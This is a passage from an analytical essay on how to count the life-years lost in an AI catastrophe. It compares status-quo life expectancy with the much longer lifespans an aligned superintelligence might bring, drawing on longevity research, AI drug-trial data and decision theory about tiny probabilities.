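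Forty years is too low for comparing AI deaths with published disease totals. The study's 2016 table gives a 31-year-old about 56 more years. If that were the average for 8.2 billion people, an AI catastrophe would destroy about 460 billion life-years, compared with 330 billion at 40 years each. Comparing the 330 billion with the study's malaria total would understate the life-years lost to AI by more than a quarter.

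Changing the life table can also change which deaths look worse. Anand and Reddy compare the death of one infant boy with the deaths of two men aged 40. On South Africa's 2016 table for men, the boy loses 60.2 years and the two men lose 55.2 between them. On the standard table, the boy loses 86.6 years and the men lose 94.4. Using a table with longer life expectancies increases the loss from an adult's death by a larger proportion than the loss from a baby's, so diseases of middle and old age rank higher.

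Bonneux also found that longer standard lifespans give more weight to deaths in old age but have little effect on comparisons between whole populations. Measured against an 80-year life table, Dutch men lost 33.9 years each at the death rates of 1900–10 and 14.0 at those of the early 1990s. Against a 50-year table, they lost 22.3 and 8.6. Using the shorter table cut both totals by more than a third but only moved the ratio between the two periods from 2.4 to 2.6. Bonneux concluded that any standard will do for comparing populations, and that the number of years lost has no meaning on its own. This is little help in deciding whether $9,200 is a good price for a life-year, because that price depends directly on the total.

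### The prospects for longer lives

The demographer S. Jay Olshansky predicted in 1990 that average life expectancy was very unlikely to pass 85. In 2024 Olshansky and colleagues revisited the question using death rates from 1990 to 2019 for the eight longest-lived countries, plus Hong Kong and the United States. Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* reports that gains in life expectancy slowed almost everywhere, except in South Korea and Hong Kong. Even in Hong Kong, which has the world's longest-lived population, the researchers expect only 12.8 percent of girls and 4.4 percent of boys born in 2019 to reach 100. For the United States the figures are 3.1 and 1.3 percent.

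Olshansky's explanation is that medicine treats diseases one at a time while aging continues. Someone who survives a heart attack at 75 still faces a growing risk of cancer and dementia. Curing any one disease therefore adds fewer years than you might expect from the number of people it kills.

The study uses "radical life extension" to mean life expectancy rising by about three years per decade, as it did in the twentieth century, which is much milder than people living for several centuries. The researchers argue that even this pace would become implausible, calculating that it would require around one in five Japanese women to live past 120. The longest verified life so far is 122 years.

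Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*. They tracked life expectancy from 1992 to 2019 in 450 regions of 13 western European countries, home to about 400 million people. Average annual gains fell by about half, from 100 days for men and 72 for women in the 1990s to 55 and 35 days in 2018–19. But most of the slowdown was in regions where life expectancy was already lower. In the regions with the longest lives, men still gained about two and a half months a year in the 2010s and women about one and a half.

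Bonnet and colleagues conclude that longevity can keep rising, and that the lagging regions have fallen behind what is already possible. They link much of the slowdown to deaths between the ages of 55 and 74, which rose in large parts of Germany and France. Gains also slowed somewhat in the leading regions, where women's life expectancy rose by 60 days a year in the 1990s and 44 in the 2010s. Even two and a half months a year adds only about eight years to life expectancy over four decades, so ordinary progress raises L0 by years rather than centuries, whether or not gains keep slowing.

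We can't learn from either study what would happen if a treatment slowed aging itself, because nobody was using such a treatment between 1990 and 2019. Olshansky and colleagues accept this, and call radical life extension implausible this century only if medicine cannot slow biological aging. A researcher interviewed in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits for now* describes past lifespans as a "glass mortality floor" under current medicine, and says historical data can't show whether anyone will break it.

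The best evidence that aging can be slowed comes from animals. Many species, from yeast to primates, age more slowly when food is limited. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* (2025) describes three newer lines of research. Silencing a single gene that affects insulin signaling can nearly double a worm's lifespan. A second approach removes senescent cells, which no longer work properly and release inflammatory signals into surrounding tissue. A third, epigenetic reprogramming, partly returns adult cells to a younger state and has extended the remaining lives of old animals.

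No one has yet shown that any of these treatments lengthens human life. A change that doubles a worm's normal life of a few weeks may do much less for a species that already lives for 80 years. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension* (2025), whose authors include a cancer cell biologist, doubts that any of the leading proposals will let people live as long as they like. They argue that slowing aging without serious side effects would be extremely difficult because the body is so interconnected. They agree with the optimists that diet and exercise alone won't produce very long lives.

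Bostrom thinks a breakthrough without superintelligence is more plausible if superintelligence is several decades away. A permanent ban would give researchers those decades, and people who are young now could benefit from a treatment that arrives in 2070. But the ban Yudkowsky and Soares want would prohibit research into better AI algorithms and the computing infrastructure behind advanced AI, which could take useful tools away from medical researchers. A ban on superintelligence alone would leave more of those tools in place, so L0 would probably be higher.

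### What would justify raising L0 from 40 to 80

Spreading the best existing medicine and living conditions would not be enough to give the average person 80 more years of life. If everyone alive had the death rates in the Global Burden of Disease study's 2016 table, the average person would have about 56 years left. Reaching 80 would require death rates lower than any large country has achieved.

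Because the risk of death doubles with every eight years of age, immediately and permanently halving death rates at every age would delay each level of risk by eight years. That would add only about seven years to the 40 people have left on average. Raising the average to 80 remaining years this way would require cutting death rates by more than 97 percent. A gradual decline would have to be about 5.6 percent every year for the rest of people's lives, several times the usual pace.

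Slowing aging is more effective because the benefit grows over time. If a treatment halved the rate at which the risk of death rises with age, and everyone got it today, the average person would have about 66 years left. Raising that average to 80 years would require slowing aging by a little over 60 percent. If the treatment arrived in 20 years instead, people would have aged in the meantime, and it would have to slow further aging by about 90 percent to reach the same average. A treatment that made old people biologically younger could reach that average while slowing later aging less.

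An analyst who thinks all of this unlikely might still have a reason to use 80, because L0 is an average over possible futures. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that people get 40 more years and a 10 percent chance that biologists working without superintelligence find treatments that give the average person 440 more. The average is then 80 years, though almost nobody would actually get about 80. If the case for a higher L0 rests on a modest chance of a very large success, the analyst should state that chance.

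Human trials would provide the most useful evidence. If a treatment delayed heart disease, cancer and dementia together, that would suggest it acts on aging itself, and a fall in overall deaths among the people taking it would be even stronger evidence. L0 is an average over everyone alive, so a drug that helped only patients in rich countries would barely change it. To raise L0 substantially, a treatment would also have to be cheap enough to reach most of the world within a few decades.

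L0 could also turn out lower than 40 if wars, pandemics or other disasters become more common. An extinction risk of 1 percent per century, Lewis's figure, would take only about a month off the average remaining life, and a risk of 10 percent would take off about a year. Because ordinary medical progress would probably add more than that, 40 years is a somewhat cautious figure for L0.

Setting L0 at 80 years instead would double the loss measured against it, from about 330 billion life-years to 656 billion, and would make a longer delay before superintelligence easier to justify. L1 would still be 17.5 times L0.

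## Estimating how long people would live if AI went well

There are no death records from a world with superintelligent medicine, so an estimate of the success-case lifespan, L1, starts from an assumption about what would still kill people there. Bostrom alone has used figures ranging from 60 years to perhaps billions.

### From billions of years to 1,400

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, considered how bad extinction would be on a person-affecting view and reached two very different answers. The first assumes that nobody alive today will survive long enough to benefit from humanity's spread into space. Sudden extinction would then mean a loss of about 40 years for each of the six billion people alive in 2003, or 240 billion life-years in total. Bostrom thought this comparable to the harm from poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be very important but would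 not outrank every other cause.

On the second answer, some people alive today survive that long. Technological progress might suddenly accelerate, or molecule-sized machines might repair the body and reverse aging. Bostrom thought it overconfident to put the chance of such survival below about 1 percent, because technology forecasts have such a poor record. Survivors might live "perhaps billions of subjective years," meaning years as they experience them. A mind running on a fast computer could live through many of these in one calendar year. A 1 percent chance of a billion years equals 10 million expected years, or 250,000 times the ordinary 40.

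In 2019 Carl Shulman used this argument against philosophers who hold a person-affecting view and conclude that the distant future hardly matters. They don't count people who might never have existed, which includes nearly everyone in the far future, because almost anything we do changes who is conceived later. Shulman replied that medicine might keep people who are alive now living long enough to use the resources of space themselves. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, and the galaxy has hundreds of billions of stars. A significant chance of their living that long would make the long-term future matter far more on a person-affecting view.

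Both arguments suggest that L1 could be enormous, but neither helps much in choosing a number. The result depends almost entirely on that number, and given the poor record of forecasting, a billion years is as hard to defend as a million or a trillion. The largest figures also depend on moving minds onto computers. If a computer copy of a person is not that person, the extra years belong to somebody else, and an analyst who counts only people alive now should leave them out.

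For *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom chose a smaller figure based on a death rate that some people already have. In developed countries, healthy people aged 20 to 25 die at a rate of about 0.05 to 0.08 percent a year, mostly from external causes such as accidents. Bostrom supposes that rejuvenation medicine could give everyone roughly this risk and keep it there. At 0.07 percent a year, the one-divided-by-m rule gives

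L1 = 1 / 0.0007 ≈ 1,430 years

which Bostrom rounds to 1,400. The two ends of the range would give 2,000 and 1,250 years.

Most people would live for less than the average, because a minority of very long lives pulls it up. Half would be dead after about 970 years. About 7 percent would die in the first century, while about 3 percent would live for more than 5,000 years. Nearly half of the 11.5 trillion life-years in the running example would come after the year 3026, so anyone who thinks we can't predict death rates a thousand years ahead has reason to distrust that part of the total.

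In the first year, a rate of 1 in 1,400 would mean about 5.9 million deaths, compared with about 64 million a year now.

### How the figure changes with its assumptions

The estimate of 1,400 years holds only if treatments that make people biologically young arrive immediately and reach everyone, and the world doesn't become more dangerous in other ways. The table changes one of these assumptions at a time.

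| Change | Average remaining years |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1,400 |
| All remaining causes of death become half as common | 2,800 |
| Treatments arrive 20 years late | 860 at the constant 2.5 percent death rate, or about 1,180 at more realistic rates |
| Treatments reach only half of people | 720 |
| War or disaster adds 0.1 percentage points to the annual death rate | 590 |
| Treatments slow aging by 90 percent but do not reverse it | About 180 |
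| Aging remains untreated | 60 |
| Treatments reach only 3,000 people | 40.0005 |

Reaching Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years requires a treatment that restores the body of a 20-year-old, not just one that stops aging. In a rich country, a 60-year-old has roughly a 1 percent chance of dying within a year, so if aging stopped at that age, that person would have about 100 years left on average. Even slowing aging by 90 percent would give the average person less than a seventh of Bostrom's figure, assuming that the risk of death otherwise doubles every eight years.

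But someone who gains 20 years from an early treatment has 20 more years in which to benefit from a better one. If medicine adds more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year, they can put off dying of old age indefinitely, which longevity advocates call escape velocity. This is more plausible with a superintelligence working on the problem, so 180 years may be too low even if the first treatments only slow aging.

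Bostrom's alternative figure of 60 years is conservative, because an aligned superintelligence could nearly reach it by spreading the best existing health conditions to the whole world, without discovering anything new about aging.

At today's overall death rate, about 14 percent of people would die during a 20-year wait for treatments, compared with 40 percent in the running example. The true share would be somewhat higher because the people now alive would be getting older. If it were 17 percent, the average would be about 1,180 years. Most of today's 75-year-olds would die before the treatments arrived, but few of today's 20-year-olds would.

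Some of those who died might also have had their brains preserved in the hope that later technology could revive them. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, Bostrom thought there was "at least a somewhat decent chance" that current preservation methods are good enough. Hardly anyone uses them, so they would make little difference to the average unless that changed.

Small risks of war or disaster matter much more over a long life. An extra 0.1 percent risk of death each year adds up to about 10 percent a century. The Second World War killed about 3 percent of the world's population, so one war on that scale every 30 years would add that much risk. This would take roughly a year off L0 but cut L1 by more than half, because the annual death rate would rise from 0.07 to 0.17 percent. Even an extra risk of 1 percent a century, which barely affects L0, would reduce L1 to about 1,250 years.

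Bostrom calls the estimate of 1,400 years conservative. It assumes people would still die from the accidents, infections and suicides that kill young adults today, but Bostrom expects aligned superintelligence to make the world safer, for example by helping governments avoid war and by countering new bioweapons. The estimate also excludes mind uploading, which would recreate a person's mind on a computer and could allow regular backups.

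Some readers thought the figure far too low. One LessWrong commenter complained that Bostrom could just as easily have picked a million or a billion years, and another guessed that people would live vastly longer than 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the number was indeed "picked somewhat arbitrarily," to illustrate that superintelligence could raise life expectancy even when the risk is high.

An average lifespan of a million years would require an annual death rate of one in a million from all causes, so the chance of a disaster that killed everyone would have to stay below 0.01 percent a century. Backup copies could save someone from a car crash, but not from a disaster that destroyed the copies too. The critics' higher figures are therefore mostly predictions about global security, because medicine alone could not make lives that long.

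Limited access to the treatments could reduce the average almost to L0. Another commenter in the thread imagined that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires would get them, which would raise the world average by a little over four hours. Each additional 1 percent of humanity treated would add 13.6 years to the average.

Commenters disagreed about whether the people who controlled the technology would share it. One expected the rich and powerful to be mostly selfish but happy to help the poor if it cost them almost nothing. Another thought it reckless to rely on the goodwill of people with total power over others, and pointed to how humans treat animals. If superintelligence made the treatments very cheap, even slight generosity would spread them widely. But a government could still withhold cheap treatments to keep control of its population.

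Several moderate setbacks together still leave L1 well above L0. Suppose the treatments arrive in 20 years and 17 percent of people die before then. If the survivors then face the extra 0.1 percent annual risk, and a fifth of humanity never gets access, the average is a little over 400 years. That is less than a third of Bostrom's figure, but about ten times L0.

### Evidence that AI would lengthen lives

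The best reason to expect a long L1 is that the human body can already function with an annual death risk of 0.07 percent, as it does in healthy 20-year-olds. Medicine would only need to keep older bodies in that condition or return them to it. Scientists have already slowed aging and partly restored old tissue in animals, even while working slowly and understanding only parts of the process. A superintelligence could pursue many more lines of research at once, and by the coherence argument, one capable of killing everyone would probably have the scientific ability this work requires.

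This argument supports the idea that rejuvenation is possible. How soon people would receive it is a separate matter, on which forecasts differ widely.

In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that powerful AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He thought human lifespans might double to about 150 years as a result. A 31-year-old who lived to 150 would have 119 years left, which is three times L0. Even this optimistic forecast is less than a tenth of Bostrom's 1,400 years, the success case in the running example.

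The five to ten years in Amodei's forecast begin when AI becomes powerful enough, so two years without a cure for aging don't refute it. They do give some early evidence on getting from an AI-designed molecule to a working medicine. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), no drug that AI had discovered or designed had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as of October 2026.

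The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. The FDA expects to decide on it in early 2027. In two large trials, 69 to 71 percent of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 percent on a placebo. Whether AI deserves the credit is disputed. Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered the drug, combined physics-based simulation with machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds, but its head of research avoids calling zasocitinib the first AI drug.

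Rentosertib is a clearer test of AI's contribution, because researchers used generative AI to select both the protein to target and the molecule that blocks it. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. AIAIAI.FYI reports that in an early trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98.4 milliliters over 12 weeks on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 milliliters on the placebo. The trial was too small and short to show whether the drug helps patients live longer. A trial with about 320 patients began in China in September 2026, and its main results are due around October 2029.

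Other results are less encouraging. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports that few AI-discovered drugs have reached human trials. The ones that have reached them tend to do better than traditional drugs in phase 1, which mainly tests safety, but the advantage may not last into later phases. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug candidate for the nerve disease ALS, but it never got beyond an early trial.

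Most drugs fail in testing. By the FDA's figures, about 70 percent move on from phase 1, 33 percent from phase 2, and 25 to 30 percent from phase 3, so only about 6 in 100 get through all three. AI could greatly reduce the time researchers spend on drugs that don't work by choosing better candidates, but each successful drug would still have to go through its own trials.

Curing single diseases such as psoriasis or lung scarring adds little to lifespan while aging continues. These drugs are better evidence about how long testing takes than about whether a superintelligence could reverse aging. Nimbus identified zasocitinib in 2020, so even if the FDA approves it on schedule, approval will come about seven years after the molecule's discovery.

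Suppose a superintelligence designed a safe rejuvenation treatment on its first day, and testing then took seven years. At today's overall death rate, about 5 percent of people would die before the treatment was ready. If everyone else received it immediately, L1 would still be above 1,300 years.

The delay could be much longer. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that human and organizational change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than AI's abilities will. They cite Amodei's prediction as an example of a view that often ignores these limits. They add that some of the AI industry's strongest critics also assume superintelligence would overcome all such obstacles.

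In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor write that adoption lags invention by decades in fields where mistakes are dangerous, including medicine. With a 50-year lag and the constant 2.5 percent death rate, the average would be about 420 years. The real figure would be higher, because most of today's children would still be alive after 50 years.

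Kapoor and colleagues don't think the delays are fixed. In their example, some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, while others reply that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are the bottleneck but ask whether trials could be sped up, for instance by testing drugs on computer models or redesigning the regulatory process. Regulators have moved quickly before, authorizing the first Covid-19 vaccines less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome.

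A treatment for aging would be harder to rush than a vaccine, because healthy people would take it for decades and regulators would tolerate few side effects. But Bostrom puts deaths at 170,000 a day, and the old and the sick might reasonably accept a risky treatment long before regulators would recommend it to a 25-year-old. If those patients could choose for themselves, the people most likely to die during a delay would get the treatment first.

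Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended work. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. Research on aging includes both kinds of task. A program can quickly check whether a molecule should bind to a protein, but finding out whether a treatment adds 30 years to human life could take 30 years. These difficulties may delay the success case, but they are little evidence of how long people would live once a superintelligence could do the open-ended work too.

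An analyst can account for a long delay by lowering either L1 or s, the probability that people alive now get the success-case lifespan. Doing both would count the delay twice.

### Whether every extra year should count in full

A lifespan of 1,400 years is 35 times as long as one of 40, but it may not be worth 35 times as much to the person living it. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that most people would value ten extra years more if they otherwise had 30 years left than if they had 1,390.

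One of the paper's models represents this with a curve that flattens as the years add up, using a typical estimate of its steepness from health economics. Applied to plain life-years, the value of a lifespan rises with the number of years to the power of 0.74. On that curve, the longer lifespan is worth

(1,400 / 40)^0.74 ≈ 14

times as much as the shorter one. The estimate comes from people thinking about ordinary lifespans, so applying it to 1,400 years is a large extrapolation. Even so, diminishing value of this kind removes more than half of the gap between the baselines and still leaves a big difference.

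On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living much longer adds little. A 31-year-old who died could then lose at most 39 years that matter, whether they would otherwise have reached an ordinary old age or had 1,400 more years of youth. A milder version might count each year after 70 as a tenth of an earlier one, which would make the 1,400 years worth about 175.

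The philosopher John Harris and the health economist Alan Williams defended a related idea called fair innings. On this view, people who die before reaching a normal lifespan miss out on a fair share of life, so health services should give people who haven't yet lived that long priority over people who have. Bostrom points out that if people normally lived to 500, a fair share would presumably rise to match. The fair-innings view can affect whose deaths an analyst weights most heavily, but it doesn't imply that the years after 70 are worth little.

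MacLean (2024), in *Longevity*, argues that people can have good reasons to go on living even if doing so would not make their lives better. Rembrandt painted nearly 100 self-portraits, and discovering another great one would not change our opinion of him as an artist. Likewise, if Uncle Joe and Aunt Tillie both lived full and happy lives, Tillie's six extra years make no difference to how good their lives were.

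MacLean makes an exception for goals that matter to a person's life as a whole. MacLean had wanted for years to visit St. Petersburg, a grandfather's birthplace, and dying before the trip would have been a real loss, unlike missing one more weekend at the beach. But someone with a thousand healthy years ahead could take on many such goals, including projects too long for any present lifetime. MacLean expects life extension to add 20 years, or 50 at most, and treats immortality as moot in practice. An argument about six extra years for Aunt Tillie may not apply to centuries of extra life.

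MacLean also accepts that a healthy person could have reasons to keep living forever. MacLean thinks people can go on enjoying old pleasures, such as rereading *Pride and Prejudice* after a long enough gap, while the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that an immortal life would eventually become boring. If life-years are meant to measure what people have reason to want, MacLean gives little reason to stop counting at 70. Life-years are a worse measure of how good a life is as a whole.

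MacLean has two different worries about immortality. The first is that choices would matter less, because part of what makes choosing a project important now is that it means giving up others for good. The second is that people value cathedrals and great art partly as gifts to later generations, and that value would disappear if the same people lived forever and nobody came after them. Both effects could make long lives less valuable than the same number of ordinary years, although MacLean doesn't estimate the size of either.

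Against the full-cup view, Bostrom argues that people confuse being old with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. Many people may not want more years in a nursing home, but they might still want more years with a young body and with their friends still alive. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. People making decisions on the patients' behalf consistently underestimated how much the patients wanted to keep their time. A year later, the surviving patients were willing to give up even less.

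The study is good evidence against assuming that life after 80 has little value to the people living it. It doesn't show how much they would value their 800th year, because the patients' choices were about a single year. But if even sick people over 80 are so unwilling to give up time, it is implausible that extra years stop being valuable at 70.

Many people may not want to live for centuries. One LessWrong commenter argued that only a scattered minority would eagerly accept a lifespan of 200 or 1,000 years, since societies would otherwise make life extension a priority. Another wrote that many religious and conservative people find the idea repellent, and mentioned the warnings in stories such as Gilgamesh against seeking immortality. Neither offered survey figures. Low public spending on life extension is weak evidence that people don't want it, because they may ignore a treatment that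 doesn't exist and that they don't expect to see.

People's stated preferences may change when they actually face the choice. A healthy 40-year-old who says that 85 years is enough is imagining the usual decline, and might decide differently at 84 with the body of a 20-year-old. The hospital study gives some reason to expect this, since other people underestimated how much life the old would want.

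If some people still refused treatment, L1 would fall by as much as if they had no access to it. If half of humanity refused, the average would be 720 years. People could also accept treatment and stop later. If 1 person in 500 stopped each year, people would stay on treatment for an average of about 370 years before stopping or dying, and those who stopped would then have an ordinary old age.

For a person who would never take the treatments, even when old, an AI catastrophe takes away an ordinary lifespan, perhaps lengthened by whatever other medicine they would accept. For someone who would use the treatments for 300 years and then stop, it takes away a little over 300 years. This approach lets each person set their own limit, whereas the full-cup view sets the same limit for everyone.

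## Combining the two lifespans under uncertainty

Nobody knows whether people alive now would get the success-case lifespan, L1, even if AI never killed anyone. Measuring AI deaths only against the status-quo lifespan, L0, as in Lewis's estimate, implicitly sets the probability of long lives, s, at zero, while using only L1 sets it at 100 percent. In Bostrom's simplest model, everyone who survives the launch of superintelligence gets the longer lifespan, so s is 100 percent whenever a launch succeeds.

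Some decisions justify an extreme value of s. A permanent ban on superintelligence puts s close to zero because it prevents the treatments along with the catastrophe. For alignment research or a delay, choosing either extreme would require more certainty than anyone has.

### The mixed baseline

The mixed baseline weights each lifespan by its probability:

mixed baseline = s × L1 + (1 − s) × L0

If s is 10 percent, this gives

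0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 140 + 36 = 176 years

which is 4.4 times L0. If all 8.2 billion people died, the loss would be about 1.44 trillion life-years.

The long lives contribute 140 of the 176 years, despite having only a one-in-ten chance. The long and ordinary lives contribute equally, about 39 years each, when s is 40 / 1,440, or about 2.8 percent. The baseline is then about 78 years, so on this method, someone who is 97 percent sure that people will live ordinary lifespans should still count about twice as many lost years as L0 alone would give.

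The length of the long lives matters as much as their probability. The table gives the mixed baseline in years.

| s | L1 = 60 | L1 = 200 | L1 = 1,400 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 40.2 | 41.6 | 53.6 |
| 10% | 42 | 56 | 176 |
| 50% | 50 | 120 | 720 |

If AI medicine could raise the average only to 60 years, even a 50 percent chance of success would add just ten years, so the exact value of s would matter little. A 50 percent chance of 200 years and a 6 percent chance of 1,400 both give a baseline of about 120 years, so two analysts could report the same baseline while disagreeing about how likely the treatments are and how well they would work.

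An analyst who can't settle on one value of L1 can average several, weighting each by its probability. Suppose that without a catastrophe there is a 60 percent chance that people live another 40 years, a 20 percent chance of 60 years, a 15 percent chance of 200 and a 5 percent chance of 1,400. The baseline is then 24 + 12 + 30 + 70 = 136 years, with just over half of it coming from the least likely outcome.

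At an s of 10 percent, the most likely result is still an average of 40 years, so a baseline of 176 years isn't a prediction that people would live that long. The figure would also be 176 if only a tenth of humanity got the treatments, as in the earlier example of unequal access. That would be a very different world, so it helps to say which one the number describes. Anyone who has already raised L0 to allow for a breakthrough by biologists working without superintelligence should leave that breakthrough out of s.

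### Which probability to use

The probability in the formula is the chance of long lives given that the catastrophe doesn't happen. A general forecast of life extension is usually lower, because it includes futures in which AI has killed everyone.

This example uses 100 equally likely futures. In 50 of them, nobody builds superintelligence soon enough to matter to people alive now. In the other 50, somebody does. It kills everyone in 20 of those and nobody in the other 30, and in 15 of those 30, life-extending treatments reach people alive now. For simplicity, the example assumes that no one gets a very long life without superintelligence.

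| Question about people alive now | Chance of long lives | Baseline in years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Will they get very long lives? | 15 in 100, or 15% | 244 |
| Will they, if there is no AI catastrophe? | 15 in 80, or about 19% | 295 |
| Will they, if superintelligence arrives and kills nobody? | 15 in 30, or 50% | 720 |
| Will they, if nobody builds superintelligence? | 0 in 50 | 40 |

A forecaster asked only whether radical life extension is coming will answer 15 percent. Using that answer for s understates the loss, because in 20 of the futures without long lives, the catastrophe is what prevents them. Dividing the 15 percent by the 80 percent probability of no catastrophe corrects the forecast to about 19 percent.

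The error grows as catastrophe becomes more likely. Suppose s is 20 percent, which gives a baseline of 312 years, but a catastrophe is 90 percent likely. The unconditional forecast of long lives is then only 2 percent, and an analyst who used it would get a baseline of 67 years. Each death would seem to take fewer years of life simply because AI was more likely to kill people. McMahan's example of a cavalry officer who is shot while a second gunman waits raises the same problem.

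Even the corrected 19 percent is wrong for many decisions, because it averages over every way of avoiding a catastrophe. A funder considering alignment research that leaves AI's arrival date unchanged should start from the 50 percent in the third row, and a parliament considering a permanent ban should start from the zero in the fourth. The baselines of 720 and 40 years come from the same set of futures.

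The 50 percent is only a starting point for the funder. It comes from the 30 futures in which superintelligence was safe anyway, whereas the research would save lives in some of the 20 where it wasn't. The funder has to estimate how often people would have received the treatments in those 20 futures if the research had worked. That share could be higher than 50 percent, because by the coherence argument the AI in those futures could probably also have transformed medicine, and some of the 30 safe futures may have been safe because the AI was weaker. It could also be lower, because narrowly avoiding catastrophe might frighten governments into shutting the system down.

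One way to estimate s is to break it into steps. The funder might think that if research prevents a catastrophe, there is a 90 percent chance that people keep using the AI, a 70 percent chance that it can then reverse aging, and a 50 percent chance that the treatments then reach most people in time. Multiplying these gives an s of about 32 percent and a baseline of roughly 470 years. Each probability has to assume that the earlier steps succeeded. Limited access and slow delivery belong in the last step, unless the funder has already lowered L1 to account for them.

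### Whether a small chance of very long lives should count

The argument for averaging the two lifespans is that people who die lose any chance of a longer life, as well as the years they would most likely have lived. If someone murders a patient who had a 10 percent chance of being cured, the patient loses that chance too. Counting only the short time the patient probably had left would understate the loss.

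Some people take this reasoning much further. The blog post *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (Reflective Altruism, 2025) quotes an argument that a 1 percent chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high. On this view, one credible model that implies enormous stakes makes the expected stakes high, almost regardless of how many other credible models imply low ones.

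For life-years, whether 1 percent is enough depends on L1. In the running example, a 1 percent chance of Bostrom's 1,400 years raises the baseline from 40 years to 53.6, an increase of a third. At that probability, the long lives would supply more than half of the baseline only if they averaged more than 3,960 years, nearly three times Bostrom's figure.

The main objection to averaging is that the mixed baseline depends most on s and L1, the numbers we know least about, so it can look more precise than it is. Starting from a baseline of 176 years, raising L0 from 40 to 50 adds only 9 years, while raising s from 10 to 20 percent adds 136 and doubling L1 to 2,800 adds 140.

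Lowering s doesn't solve the problem if L1 has no limit, because a large enough L1 can offset any s above zero. At an s of one in a million, a success-case lifespan of a billion years, like the one Bostrom once contemplated, still adds 1,000 years to the baseline.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) illustrates the difficulty with a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket for 10 years, with a 99.9 percent chance of working. Each later ticket offers ten times as many years as the one before and is about 0.1 percent less likely to work. Every trade looks good. After 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and dies that night.

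Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory for weighing probabilities against benefits has at least one of three unattractive features. It may be reckless, meaning that giving up any sure benefit is better if it brings a tiny chance of a sufficiently large one. It may be timid, meaning that a slightly lower probability of a prize is sometimes not worth accepting, however much the prize grows. Or it may imply that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Averaging life-years is reckless, because each added year counts as much as the last and there is no limit to how many there could be.

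Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. This could justify ignoring a one-in-a-million chance of living a billion years, but it is a poor reason to ignore a 10 percent chance of living 1,400 years. Even a 1 percent chance is hardly negligible, since people insure their homes against less likely events.

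The rule also needs careful wording. Beckstead and Thomas point out that almost any outcome becomes improbable if we describe it in enough detail. At an s of 10 percent, the chance that a person gets the treatments and then dies in one particular future year is always below 1 in 10,000. If we ignored every outcome less likely than that, we would ignore all the long lives, one year at a time. If we counted in days, we could ignore the ordinary lives too. They describe a better version that sets aside only the best and worst extremes of the whole range of outcomes, and uses those to break ties.

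Ignoring tiny probabilities gives no reason to prefer L0 to L1 if the tiny probability is the chance that a project works. If the risk reduction in Lewis's model, about 1.3 in a million, is too small to count, the project counts as saving no life-years on either baseline.

Another response is to give more weight to bad outcomes. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk, which Beckstead and Thomas discuss, allows a cautious person to treat a 10 percent chance of the better outcome as if it were smaller. Squaring the probability, for example, makes 10 percent count as 1 percent and lowers the baseline from 176 years to 53.6. But a large enough L1 can still outweigh everything else.

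Putting a ceiling on the value of a life solves this problem. If no lifespan could be worth more than 2,000 ordinary years, a one-in-a-million chance of a billion years would add less than a day to the baseline. But Beckstead and Thomas doubt that the value of extra happy years has such a limit, and a ceiling also has strange results. For example, someone guaranteed 2,000 years would refuse to trade them for a 99.9 percent chance of a trillion years.

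Other objections to ceilings have less force here. If the world's total value had a ceiling, helping people today might matter less because of good things that happened long ago in distant galaxies. Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, similarly argues that refusing long-shot bets can make our choices depend on events in ancient Egypt. A separate ceiling for each person largely avoids this, because nothing that happened to the ancient Egyptians brings anyone alive today closer to their own ceiling. Counting only people alive now also fixes the number of people, so limiting the value of each life limits the total.

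No known rule for long shots fits everyone's intuitions. Tarsney (2024), in *Against anti‐fanaticism*, argues that we can't fully satisfy the intuition against such bets without giving up a very plausible principle, such as one that rules out circular preferences. But an analyst who uses an L1 of 1,400 years and an s of at least 1 percent doesn't need to resolve this problem. With an L1 of a billion years and an s of one in a million, the result depends almost entirely on how the analyst treats tiny probabilities. It is better to report such a case separately than to include it in the average.

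### How valuing later years less shrinks the gap

Some people care less about a year of life the further away it is. With a discount rate of ρ a year, a lifespan with a constant annual death rate of m is worth 1 / (m + ρ) years. At Bostrom's medium rate of 3 percent, the two lifespans are worth

L0: 1 / (0.025 + 0.03) ≈ 18 years
L1: 1 / (0.0007 + 0.03) ≈ 33 years

so the long life is worth 1.8 times the short one, instead of 35. At an s of 10 percent, the mixed baseline is then only 8 percent above the discounted L0.

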